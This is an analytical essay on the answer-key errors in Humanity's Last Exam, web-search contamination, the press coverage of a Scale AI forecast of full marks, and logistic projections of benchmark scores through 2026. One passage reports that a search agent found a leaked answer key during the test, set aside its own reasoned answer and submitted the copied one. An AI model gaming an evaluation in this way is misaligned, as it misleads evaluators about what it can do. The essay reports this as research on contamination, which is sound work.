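With *h* at 20%, an error rate of just 3.5% among the submissions produces the makers' 15.4%. Better screening models raise the error rate among the questions that pass. If they solve 90% of the sound questions instead of 80%, the example's 5% error rate among submissions becomes 34% after screening.

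Human review should have brought the share of wrong answers back down, but reviewers could skip any solution that took more than five minutes to verify, and most solutions on an exam like this one must take longer than that.

The scores on HLE-Verified fit this explanation. A question that got in because its key was wrong didn't have to be hard, so with the right key it should be easier than the rest. All seven models scored higher on the repaired questions than on the others, the weaker models by a wide margin. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the repaired questions and about 24% on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the rest include the uncertain questions, some of which may also have wrong keys, and because the models had a part in the repairs. A sceptic of the filter might doubt that these problems explain the whole 19-point gap, but nothing in the table rules out that they do.

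### The noise ceiling

Wrong answers in the key limit honest scores. If 15% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 85%, because the judge marks 375 of its 2,500 right answers as wrong. Researchers, including the exam's makers, call this limit the noise ceiling. The makers intend HLE-Rolling, their updated version of the exam, for when models reach the ceiling.

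Chemistry and biology together make up 18% of the exam, or 450 questions. If FutureHouse's rounded figure of 30% holds for all of them, 135 have bad answers, and a perfect model would lose 5.4 points. If the exam makers' error rate of 18% is right, 81 have bad answers, and the model would lose 3.2 points. The 15% already includes these losses.

The makers' estimate puts the ceiling between about 80% and 90%, allowing for the margin of error. If models lost a point on every text-only question that Alibaba's team corrected, and questions with images have errors at the same rate, the ceiling would be 74%. That is probably too low, since models got 8% to 20% of the corrected questions right even before the repairs, but the 689 uncertain questions may contain more errors.

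A model can score above the ceiling only by giving the same wrong answers as the key. The next table shows how many it would have to give if it got every sound question right.

| Share of the key that is wrong | To score 90% | To score 95% | To score 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 50% | 90% |
| 15% | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 26% | 62% | 81% | 96% |

A model could match some wrong answers without having learned the key, by sharing a common misconception with the author or guessing what the author meant by a badly worded question. Matching two-thirds of them would be hard to explain this way, particularly when the answer is a number produced by an algebra mistake. A score of 95% or more would therefore suggest either that the model had learned the key or that the key is more accurate than the audits indicate.

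Zhai and colleagues released their corrections, so a tester can check whether a model is reasoning or has memorised the key by counting how often it gives the old answer to questions where the key is demonstrably wrong. A model that reasons its way to an answer should rarely give the old one, while a model that has memorised the key will give it often.

### Finding the answers online

A model may have seen the questions in training, and one that can search the web may also look up the answers during the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues measured how often models looked up the answers. They work at Scale AI, and Han is also one of the exam's organisers, so they were reporting a weakness in their own test.

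They ran three search agents from Perplexity on the exam in May and June 2025 and logged every page the agents retrieved. For 80 to 86 of the questions, about 3.4%, an agent found a copy of the exam on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. The official copy there requires users to request access, but other people had uploaded open copies with the answers included. In one case, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, compared it with the one in the copy, and submitted the copied one.

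Agents scored higher on these questions than on the others, by more than 10 points for Sonar Pro and 20 for Sonar Deep Research. The questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues tested the agents on them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15 points, which shows that the copies had helped.

Fifteen points on 84 questions is about 13 correct answers, or half a percentage point on the whole exam. That could change which model ranks first when scores are close, but it is well within the two-point margin of error and far too small to explain the gains from tools described in the previous section.

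The true effect may be larger, because the researchers checked only for Hugging Face addresses containing "hle" and so missed copies under other names and answers on other sites. Scores also fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research, when the researchers limited the search to pages from before the exam's release. Later pages had evidently helped somewhat, though Perplexity's date filter is incomplete. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Han and colleagues suspect that those companies' search tools could not read the site's data previews, a limitation that may not last.

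*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak. An agent's search results may reveal only that the question belongs to a benchmark, lead to the article or passage the question was based on, or contain the answer itself. The second kind is harder to classify than a copied answer on an exam of expert knowledge. A good researcher would also find the right article, but finding it can spare the agent most of the reasoning that the question was meant to test.

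Each of the usual safeguards can fail. Dataset makers insert a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the dataset and exclude it from training, but Han and colleagues found copies of the exam from which someone had removed the string. Restricting access to the official copy leaves unofficial copies available, and a blocklist covers only the sites someone thought to add. Han and colleagues recommend using several filters together, searching the agents' logs for the text of the questions, and publishing those logs with the score. They also asked for some of the open copies to be removed or restricted.

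The audits add to the problem because FutureHouse and Alibaba both put their vetted questions on Hugging Face. Anyone who wants a more reliable test can use them, but a model with web search can also find the answers there. The held-out questions avoid this because they are unpublished. However, they would not reveal the errors in the public key, and they probably contain errors too if they went through the same filter.

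### The same problem in FrontierMath

Other benchmarks have had wrong answers too. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and all but twelve are private. On 12 June 2026, Epoch released a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

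Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, so 42% were affected. The hardest group, Tier 4, was no worse than the others, with 19 of its 50 problems affected. As with Alibaba's repairs, the 42% covers errors of any kind, so a perfect model would not necessarily have scored 58% on the old version.

After the FrontierMath correction, scores rose for all models and the rankings stayed much the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts. Zhai and colleagues had seen the same pattern on Humanity's Last Exam four months earlier. In both cases the old scores ranked the models reasonably well but were a poor measure of how many questions each could answer.

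Epoch replaced the faulty problems in its main benchmark and began testing models again on the new version. The public set of Humanity's Last Exam has stayed fixed since April 2025, so a model that gives the correct acceptance rate for speculative decoding is still marked wrong.

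## March 2026: what Scale AI predicted and how it was reported

Calvin Zhang, research lead at Scale AI, told the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, that AI would soon earn full marks on Humanity's Last Exam. The paper published his forecast on 30 March 2026. Zhang had worked on the exam, and Scale AI lists him among the staff behind it under his full name, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang.

The Mail's article is now hard to find, and the forecast is available mainly through other outlets' reports. Those outlets quote Zhang directly on other matters but only paraphrase the prediction, so its exact wording is uncertain.

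### The closest versions of the forecast

The same evening, the British broadcaster GB News published *Artificial intelligence ready to score full marks* (Donaldson, 2026), which reported that researchers at Scale predicted AI could reach full marks within about twelve months. A day later, the Azerbaijani site AzerNEWS published *AI models are nearing "Last Exam of Humanity"* (Aliyeva, 2026), which cited Zhang as saying that some models could reach 100% within months or a year. Particle's digest of the coverage, *Rapid AI Gains Put 'Humanity's Last Exam' Within Reach*, gives the period as "months to about a year".

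The outer limit is the same in all three, and two also mention a shorter period. The coverage seems to go back to one article, so the Mail probably printed a range and Donaldson kept only the outer limit.

The outlets agree less on who made the forecast. Aliyeva attributes it to Zhang, Donaldson to "researchers at Scale", and Particle to the benchmark's developers. Aliyeva is probably right, because Zhang is the only Scale employee any of these outlets quotes, but only her article attributes the forecast to Zhang.

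Zhang's quoted remarks are about the past. He said that Scale had wanted a test that only a handful of people on earth could solve, and he praised the "insane progress" of language models in recent years. He gives no probability, trend line or other reason for choosing a year in any of the reports. Scale AI does not appear to have published its own forecast or a calculation behind Zhang's.

Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, had earlier written that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. The best score at that point on Scale's leaderboard, where models work without tools, was 37.5%.

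### How "could" became "on the brink"

The Mail's headline may have dropped the word "could" before anyone else retold the story. Briefly's *AI is just one year away from beating 'Humanity's Last Exam'* is a short digest that links to the Mail's website, and its title is probably the Mail's own headline. Donaldson's article opens with AI "on the brink" of full marks and uses "could" only further down.

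Other outlets kept the word "could" but changed what they said AI could do. Asianet Newsable's *AI Could Beat All Human Experts Within a Year* (2026), published in India on 2 April, cites the Mail as its source. AI Domain News' *AI Could Beat Every Human Expert Within a Year* (2026), a blog post whose publisher says AI tools helped draft it, also cites the Mail as its source.

| Outlet | Headline or opening | Further down |
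|---|---|---|
| Briefly | AI "is just one year away" | a perfect score is "imminent" |
| GB News (Donaldson) | AI is "on the brink" of full marks | AI "could" reach full marks within about twelve months |
| AzerNEWS (Aliyeva) | models are "nearing" the exam | some models "could" reach 100% within months or a year |
| Particle | the exam is "within reach" | top models "could approach" full marks within months to about a year |
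| Asianet Newsable | AI "could beat all human experts" within a year | a perfect score "may happen faster than expected" |
| AI Domain News | AI "could beat every human expert" within a year | that moment "may be months away" |

The jump from an exam to all human experts seems to start from the phrase "universal expert", which both Donaldson and Asianet Newsable use for a person with a near-perfect score. The phrase fairly describes the breadth the exam demands. But the exam's 2,500 questions cover more than a hundred subjects, an average of fewer than 25 each, which is far too few to cover what specialists in any one subject know. AI Domain News goes further and writes of the "combined knowledge of every human expert on Earth".

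Zhang does not seem to have claimed this. Asianet Newsable's own article ends with his view that creativity, judgement and hands-on expertise, such as in surgery, would probably remain hard for AI. Its headline also uses the word "warn" for the researchers' comments, although Zhang was complimenting the companies that build the models.

AI Domain News also claims that graduate students scored close to 90% on the same questions. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang's remark that only a handful of people could solve them. If the claim were true, the exam would be a poor test of whether AI had overtaken experts.

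The same post also repeats an older forecast. Fortune (2025) had quoted a note by a commentator named Downing, written just after OpenAI released Deep Research, which said that the exam "could be saturated within the next 12 months" if models improved on it as fast as weaker models had on earlier exams. AI Domain News credits the prediction to "researchers" and doesn't mention that the twelve months had already passed. At the end of February 2026, the highest reported scores were about 48% without tools, for Gemini 3 Deep Think, and 53% with tools, so the exam was far from saturated either way.

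### Factual slips in the coverage

Most of the outlets misreported the 70,000 attempts logged while the exam was being made as 70,000 questions. Many of those attempts were probably rewordings of the same question. Aliyeva describes a pool of 70,000 questions "prepared by scientists from 50 countries", and Donaldson, Asianet Newsable and Particle make a similar mistake. AI Domain News correctly calls them "attempts".

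Donaldson and Asianet Newsable also date the first scores to 2024 or "two years ago", but the exam and its first results came out in January 2025. The mistake may have arisen because GPT-4o, which scored about 3%, came out in 2024. The error makes progress look slower than it was, since the whole rise took about thirteen months.

Asianet Newsable reports that Gemini scored 18.8% "in a previous attempt", but that score belongs to an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the longer first version of the exam. The comparison is therefore between different models and different versions of the exam. Particle's digest says the makers fixed the exam at 2,500 questions and kept many of them secret, but all 2,500 are public and the secret questions form a separate set.

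### Olszewska's condition

The coverage quotes only one person from an AI developer, Kate Olszewska, a product manager at Google DeepMind. She told the Mail that a perfect score could come "pretty quickly" if "we truly cared about this as the only thing in life", but she gave no date. No company meets that condition, because developers also want their models to write software, hold conversations and run cheaply.

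Her remark supports the view that known methods could achieve a perfect score. It hardly supports the one-year limit, which depends on what developers actually do. It also doesn't show whether a company that cared only about the score would improve its models' expert reasoning or merely drill them on questions like the exam's.

Donaldson kept her condition. Asianet Newsable softened it to "if more focus is given to this goal", which sounds like something a company might soon decide to do. Particle reports that the exam's developers framed full marks as "a goal rather than a guarantee", which may be an imprecise version of the same remark. Full marks are an odd goal for Scale, since it doesn't build the models that lead its leaderboard.

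Olszewska also had a stake, since her employer made the model whose score appears in all these articles, but her statements were more careful than the headlines.

### Nguyen's quotation was older than the forecast

Tung Nguyen, who teaches computer science and engineering at Texas A&M University, wrote 73 of the exam's 2,500 public questions, the second most of any contributor. Donaldson quotes him after Zhang and Olszewska, as a more measured voice. But the quotes match those in *Don't Panic*, a release the university published on 25 February 2026, almost five weeks before the Mail's article. Nguyen was talking about the exam, and there is no sign that he had heard Zhang's forecast.

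Donaldson also quotes Nguyen as calling the exam one of the clearest assessments of the gap between AI and human intelligence. In the university's release, that sentence begins with "For now" and ends with Nguyen's judgement that the gap "remains wide". Donaldson reports Nguyen's view that the weaker models' results show large gaps, but the GB News article omits his hint that the exam might not always measure the gap. That hint is compatible with Zhang's prediction.

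Nguyen mainly argued that people are tempted to see human-level understanding when AI does well on tests made for humans. He said intelligence also involves depth, context and specialised expertise, and he thought the exam was a useful reminder of this. His argument relied on the best models' scores at the time, which were between 40% and 50%. If a model got nearly everything right, he would have to accept that it had this depth or say that short-answer questions can't detect it. In its release, the university leans towards the second answer, commenting that exams designed for people do not necessarily measure intelligence when an AI takes them.

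He also had a stake in the exam, as the co-author who contributed the most questions in mathematics and computer science. That would incline him to think the exam was good, and perhaps that it would last.

### Scale AI's interest in the forecast

Scale AI sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. It also ranks some of those developers' models on a leaderboard, and the press took the scores from that leaderboard.

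Scale has a commercial interest in predicting rapid progress, because the prediction is flattering to its customers and suggests that they will soon need harder tests, which Scale can supply. But Zhang was telling a newspaper that his employer's best-known exam might be maxed out within a year, and a firm that wanted only to promote the exam would have said something else.

These interests are a reason not to take the forecast on Zhang's word, though they don't make it wrong. Without any published reasoning, the coverage offers little beyond his word. He may have known more than outsiders did, since Scale has the private questions and works with developers who test models before releasing them. But no report mentions him citing inside knowledge, so this possibility makes the forecast only slightly more credible.

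A critic might call the scoreboard a bigger worry, because Scale AI made the prediction and also publishes the figures that people will use to check it. This is fairly simple to remedy, since the questions and marking instructions are public and other testers already run the exam.

### What the forecast left open

Nobody reported what would count as full marks. Taken literally, the phrase means matching the answer key on all 2,500 questions, including those where the key is wrong. Particle's "approach full marks" is a more sensible target, but it needs a specific score. A score of 90% means 250 answers marked wrong, 95% means 125, and 99% means 25.

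Zhang's "could" is just as vague. If he meant a one-in-five chance, a miss would be likely and would hardly count against him, but if he meant nine in ten, it would be a serious error. A single forecast this vague can't show how good his judgement is, whether or not it comes true.

The reports don't mention tools either. Models score higher with search and code than without, so the starting score depends on whether the forecast includes tool use. The reports also don't specify which version of the exam Zhang meant. This matters because Alibaba's repairs to the answer key raised scores without any change to the models.

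Scores also depend on who runs the test, and testers already differed by a point or two on Gemini 3.1 Pro. AI Domain News cites 48.1% for a system from Zoom, the video-call company, that has several models work together and check one another's answers, though it is debatable whether that counts as a model. Gaps of two or three points matter little when scores are near 50%, but they could decide whether a model has passed 95%.

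The outlets quote scores of 45.9% for Gemini and 34.2% for Anthropic's Claude. The Claude score is close to Scale's own figure for Claude Opus 4.6 and well below Google's, so the Mail almost certainly took its numbers from Scale's board. Zhang's forecast therefore makes most sense as a claim about where tool-free scores on the public questions were heading.

The forecast, stated so that anyone can check it, is that by 30 March 2027 at least one AI model will have a near-perfect score on the 2,500 public questions without using tools. The score may come from Scale AI or from another tester who uses the same questions and marking instructions. A high score with tools, or on a repaired version of the exam, would count only under a looser reading of the forecast.

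## Did the evidence of March 2026 support the forecast?

The best score without tools rose from 8.0% in January 2025 to 45.9% in February 2026, the figure given in press reports. That is an average gain of 2.9 points a month. At that pace, the score would reach about 84% in March 2027 and 100% around September 2027, more than five months after Zhang's outer limit.

A straight line can't fit the scores for long, though. This one is below zero in October 2024 and passes 100% in the autumn of 2027.

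### Projecting the scores with an S-shaped curve

Forecasters of test scores usually prefer a logistic curve, which starts flat near 0%, is steepest in the middle and flattens again near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that a model's score rises roughly in step with its ability, except when the test is far too hard for it and it scores close to 0%, or far too easy and it scores close to 100%. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses the same shape but fits it only to the best models at each point in time. The formula has two unknowns, so two scores are enough to determine the curve.

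The calculation uses log-odds. The odds of a right answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The log-odds of a score of 8.0% are ln(0.080 / 0.920), or −2.44, and those of a score of 45.9% are ln(0.459 / 0.541), or −0.16. The log-odds therefore rose by 2.28 in thirteen months, or 0.175 a month, so the odds of a right answer doubled about every four months. If that monthly gain stayed constant, the score would follow a logistic curve.

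A score of 90% corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20, which is 2.36 above the best model's. At 0.175 a month, closing that gap takes 13.5 months from February 2026, until early April 2027, just after the limit. The table shows the results for the other thresholds. It also shows the calculation with different starting points and with a ceiling of 85%, the score a perfect model would get if the makers' estimate of errors in the answer key is right.

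| Projection to and beyond February 2026 | Score in March 2027 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from o1 (8.0%, January 2025) | 84% | May 2027 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Logistic from o1 (8.0%, January 2025) | 89% | April 2027 | August 2027 | mid-2028 |
| Logistic from GPT-5 (25.3%, August 2025) | 86% | June 2027 | October 2027 | September 2028 |
| Logistic from o3 (20.3%, April 2025) | 80% | October 2027 | April 2028 | mid-2029 |
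| Logistic from o1, with a ceiling of 85% | 79% | never | never | never |

None of these projections supports full marks by the end of March 2027. The most favourable one makes a score of 90% by then borderline, and a lenient reader could call that score near-perfect. The shorter end of Zhang's range, "months", has even less support, because the most favourable curve reaches only about 74% in September 2026.

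On the logistic curve, each halving of the errors takes roughly the same time once scores are high, so the last few points come slowly. Going from 90% to 99% takes nearly fourteen months, slightly longer than going from 46% to 90%.

### How far to trust a curve through two points

The evidence of March 2026 supported the forecast only weakly. A curve with two unknowns passes exactly through any two scores, so the fit doesn't show how wrong it may be. Measurement error in the scores has little effect. For example, using Scale's later figure of 46.44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro moves the forecast date for reaching 90% by about a week, while the choice of starting point moves it by six months.

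The reason is that progress was uneven. The best model's log-odds rose by 0.36 a month from January to April 2025, 0.07 from April to August, 0.19 from August to November, and 0.12 from November to February 2026. Almost half of the total gain came in the first three months. The gain measured in those months is also the least reliable, because the screening of questions had lowered the launch scores. Log-odds exaggerate the problem, because on that scale a rise from 8% to 20% is about equal to a rise from 50% to 75%. The projection from o3 doesn't use the launch scores, so a cautious forecaster might have preferred it to the one from o1.

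The S-shape is an assumption. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted straight lines and two kinds of S-curve, the logistic and the lopsided Gompertz, to the record scores on five tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the logistic curve fitted far better than the line. On MMLU it fitted only slightly better, and on two mathematics tests the line fitted better. On HumanEval, a programming test, the best-fitting curve levelled off at an impossible 104%. Each fit used only seven to ten scores, too few to show which shape is right, but the results give little reason to insist on an S-curve for a test on which scores were still below 50%.

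### Reasons to expect a faster rise

More computation per question could have brought the date forward. Gemini 3 Deep Think, the slower-reasoning mode, had already scored 48.4% in February 2026. If its score replaces Gemini 3.1 Pro's in the calculation from January 2025, the curve reaches 90% around the start of March 2027, inside the limit. This small change in the data reverses the verdict for 90%, which the favourable curve had only narrowly missed, but makes little difference for 95% or 99%.

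Scores with tools support the forecast only if there is reason to expect them to improve faster than they had been. Tools raised the best score in February 2026 to 53.1%. If scores with tools then improved at the rate of 0.175 log-odds a month, they would pass 90% in February 2027. But Deep Research had scored 26.6% in February 2025, so the gain over the following year was only 0.095 log-odds a month. At that rate, scores with tools would reach 90% in December 2027.

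Precedent is the better argument for the forecast. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months. The next table shows how long three well-known tests lasted, and when Humanity's Last Exam would reach the same stage if it lasted as long.

| Test | Launch | Score near the top | Time taken | Same time from January 2025 |
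|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | about 88%, mid-2024 | 45 months | October 2028 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 93.2%, December 2025 | 25 months | February 2027 |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | 94%, September 2026 | 22 months | November 2026 |

The date for GPQA Diamond is the date of GPT-5.2 Pro's result in *GPQA Diamond*, There's AI For That's list of published scores. Over the next four months, the top score rose by barely one point, to 94.4%, as expected of a saturated test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* called the test "clearly saturated".

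In March 2026, GPQA Diamond was the one of these precedents that most supported the forecast, since FrontierMath's best score had been about 41% at the end of 2025. Applying GPQA Diamond's lifespan to Humanity's Last Exam would have given a date of February 2027, close to Zhang's forecast, while applying MMLU's would have given late 2028.

Time since launch is a crude measure, however, because some tests start out much harder than others. A better measure is how long scores on other tests took to rise from the exam's March 2026 level to near the top. The best model at MMLU's launch scored 43.9%, and leading models took nearly four years to reach 88%. Scores on FrontierMath rose from about 41% to 94% in nine months. That result was not available in March 2026, and Epoch AI's corrections to the problems in June probably account for part of the rise. But it shows that a rise as fast as the one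 Zhang expected was possible, at least in mathematics.

### Reasons to expect a slower rise

The questions that models still get wrong include the hardest ones and most of the ones with a wrong answer in the key. A better model gains nothing on questions with a wrong key. All the curves in the first table are based on the assumption that the remaining questions are like the ones models already get right.

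Results for individual questions give some idea of what AI had yet to solve. Stanford's AIMS Lab has collected the answers of 19 systems to 1,792 of the exam's questions, though with many gaps. The best single model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 45.7%, and a system that combined the answers of several models scored 52.2%. Combining models should have helped more if they had been failing on very different questions. One question that no system solved asks for the structures of three products of a chemical reaction. GPT-5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the combined system all got it wrong. Such a failure could mean either that the question is very hard or that the answer key is wrong.

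Scores had already stalled on another test, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real programming problems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a case where faulty marking held scores down, because some of its automatic checks reject correct solutions. The paper calls a test stagnant rather than saturated when its top models can't be told apart but still score well below the maximum.

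Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 tests and found 29 of them highly saturated. Tests written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age, and larger tests resisted it better than smaller ones. Humanity's Last Exam is both large and written by experts. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 tests had private questions. The study is a weak guide to when models will max out the exam, because it measures whether a test can still separate the top models, and a test can stop doing that when their scores are well below 90%.

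Evidence from other tests is mixed on whether errors in the answer key set a firm ceiling on scores. Researchers who checked 5,700 of MMLU's questions in 2024 estimated that 6.5% had errors, which would put the ceiling at about 93.5%, and the curve that Krakauer fitted to MMLU's record scores levels off at 94%. Krakauer's curve for GPQA Diamond levels off at 92%, which agrees with an estimate by Epoch AI, reported by LabIndex, that about 8% of its questions may be invalid. But models went past 92%, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, with only about seven questions wrong.

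An audit can overstate how many points models will lose to the errors it finds. A model can more easily match a wrong answer key on GPQA Diamond, where every question has four options and a guess will match the wrong key a quarter of the time. Three-quarters of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam have no options. Its ceiling may well be higher than 85%, but a model is much less likely to exceed that ceiling by luck than it would be on GPQA Diamond.

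Scores could also rise more slowly if developers lose interest in the exam. Testers drop tests that no longer separate the best models. Vals AI, for example, has archived its *GPQA Diamond* page because it no longer runs that test on new models. Once testers drop a test, a developer gains little from the last few points. In early 2026, testers had not dropped Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis kept it when rebuilding its index around business tasks, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Loss of interest would be more likely to delay the rise from 90% to 99% than the rise to 90%.

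### Earlier forecasts about the exam were too fast

By March 2026 the exam had been out for over a year, and the deadlines for several forecasts about it had passed. In February 2025, McKenna had reported a forecast by Frank Downing, a research director at the investment firm ARK Invest, that models would saturate the exam within twelve months. Downing based his forecast on precedent, the same kind of evidence that the table of earlier tests provides. A year later, models were only about halfway to full marks.

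Phan and colleagues had been more cautious, suggesting that models "could" reach 50% by the end of 2025. Scores without tools fell well short of that, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed 50% with tools in February 2026. If tools are allowed, the forecast was off by about two months. That miss hardly counts against Phan and colleagues, since they had presented 50% only as a possibility.

Amateur and semi-professional forecasters did worse:

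| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, early forecast (14 people) | median 64.6%, middle half from 50.6% to 75.1% |
| Metaculus, mid-2025 (24 people) | 55.4% |
| Manifold, August 2025 | 79% chance of a score above 40% |

The first of these comes from Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025), a question on a forecasting site. The actual result was below the range that contained the middle half of the forecast, even counting scores with tools. The later Metaculus estimate was better but still far too high. In Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam*, a play-money betting market, traders gave only a 13% chance to a best score between 30% and 40%, where Scale's board ended the year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public predictions, lists a commentator on X who expected 75%.

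The groups were small, and they probably attracted people who expected rapid progress. Even so, these errors were all in the same direction, which gave anyone judging Zhang's forecast in March 2026 good reason to discount it.

Forecasters in early 2026 expected slower progress. On 7 February, users of the site Good Judgment Open predicted the highest score the Center for AI Safety would report for the exam as of 18 December 2026. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) shows a 45% chance of a score between 55% and 65%, a 21% chance of one between 65% and 75%, and no chance of anything higher. The logistic curve from o1 reaches about 83% by that date. The question was a day old and Gemini 3.1 Pro had not been released, so the forecast would probably have risen a little by March.

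That same month, traders on Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score* put the chance at 5% for 2026 and 36% for 2027. The market had only eight traders, so it is weak evidence, but nothing on either site supports the view that near-perfect scores were months away.

### Forecasts of AI progress in general were mostly too slow

Forecasters who had looked at other tests did not share this bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the best scores of 2025 on five tests of skills relevant to AI research with predictions made by 421 people at the start of that year. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the forecast of 62% was 20 points too low.

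The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, at 88% against an actual 80.9%. Some forecasters had argued that the best score, then about 72%, was on the steep part of an S-curve and would soon reach the top. That argument was reasonable, but it led to a wrong forecast over just one year. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions explain the shortfall, since it estimates that only 5% to 10% are faulty. It also found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had run. With an error of 20 points, as on Cybench, the actual score on Humanity's Last Exam could be anywhere from 69% to 100%, against the projected 89%.

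Seven months after Zhang's forecast, a broader review by Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of AI progress with various groups' predictions. The public greatly underestimated that progress, as did superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions. AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

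Todd was among the forecasters who underestimated progress. In August 2025 he expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The experts on the panel he had joined were further off on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. Their median forecast for 2026 was 14%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, but Todd writes that the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025. The log-odds calculation avoids one mistake Todd says he made, which was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% as small, when on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

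Forecasters overestimated progress on this exam but underestimated it almost everywhere else. This may be mostly because few people bet on the exam, and those who did were probably enthusiasts. Todd's examples also come mainly from mathematics and programming, where progress was fastest, while 59% of the exam is about other subjects.

Todd suggests a rule of thumb that what company leaders expect in six months will take six to eighteen. The rule may not fit Zhang exactly, because he doesn't run a company that builds models. Applied to his outer limit of a year, it gives a range from March 2027 to March 2029. All the dates for 95% in the first table fall within that range, except under the 85% ceiling, where scores never reach 95%.

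## April to December 2026: scores since the forecast

On 7 April 2026, eight days after the Daily Mail published Zhang's forecast, Anthropic released *System Card* (2026), a long report on its tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a summary of the exam results. These were new records, up from about 48% and 53% at the end of February. The most favourable curve in the previous section gave about 55% without tools for April, so the new score was slightly above it.

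### Scores without tools

None of the later scores in this table beats the April one:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score without tools | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | Anthropic |
| 8 April | Muse Spark | 42.8% | Meta |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9% | Anthropic |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | OpenAI |
| August | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% (text-only questions) | Artificial Analysis |
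| August | Claude Opus 5 | 54.9% (text-only questions) | Artificial Analysis |
| 24 November | Leader of Scale AI's board | 54.80% ± 1.94 | Scale AI |
| 24 November | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.12% ± 1.95 | Scale AI |

The other three April scores come from There's An AI For That. It gives no test conditions for Opus 4.7, though the model's score of 46.9% would be consistent with a test without tools. The August scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. The August and November dates are when the scores were listed on the leaderboards, and the tests may have been run well before then.

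The top score on Scale AI's leaderboard is 54.8%, about eight points above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 46.44%. Artificial Analysis measured similar scores for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, so the leader may be one of those two, but it could also be a newer model on a lower reasoning setting. Only one other entry scored above Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 46.50%, which is a negligible difference.

### Scores with tools

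With tools, the record barely moved for five months and then rose quickly:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score with tools | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% | Anthropic |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | 63.8% | OpenAI |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 63.6% | OpenAI |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | Anthropic |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | OpenAI |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 70.0% | Moonshot |
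| By November | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | Anthropic |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | Anthropic |

The dates are the models' release dates. The scores for Fable 5 and Opus 5 come from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, and the three latest Claude scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The two companies report the same score for GPT-6 Astra but differ by 0.6 points on Fable 5.1, for which OpenAI reports 65.0%.

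Moonshot, a Chinese company, set the October record of 70.0% on the full set of questions, with its model at maximum reasoning effort. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which collects published scores, took the figure from Moonshot's launch table. Fable 5.2 passed that score seventeen days later, on the release date given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### How well would the newest models do without tools?

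Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, give only the scores with tools. Anthropic's comparison table leaves the exam score blank for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On 23 November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its technical summaries, listed Gemini 4 Argon but not Carbon or Gemini 4 Neon.

Fable 5.2 would score roughly 66% without tools if they helped it about as much as they appear to have helped three other models. Tools added 7.9 points to Mythos Preview's score. Fable 5 and Opus 5 scored 8.3 and 8.7 points higher, respectively, in OpenAI's figures with tools than in Artificial Analysis' figures without them.

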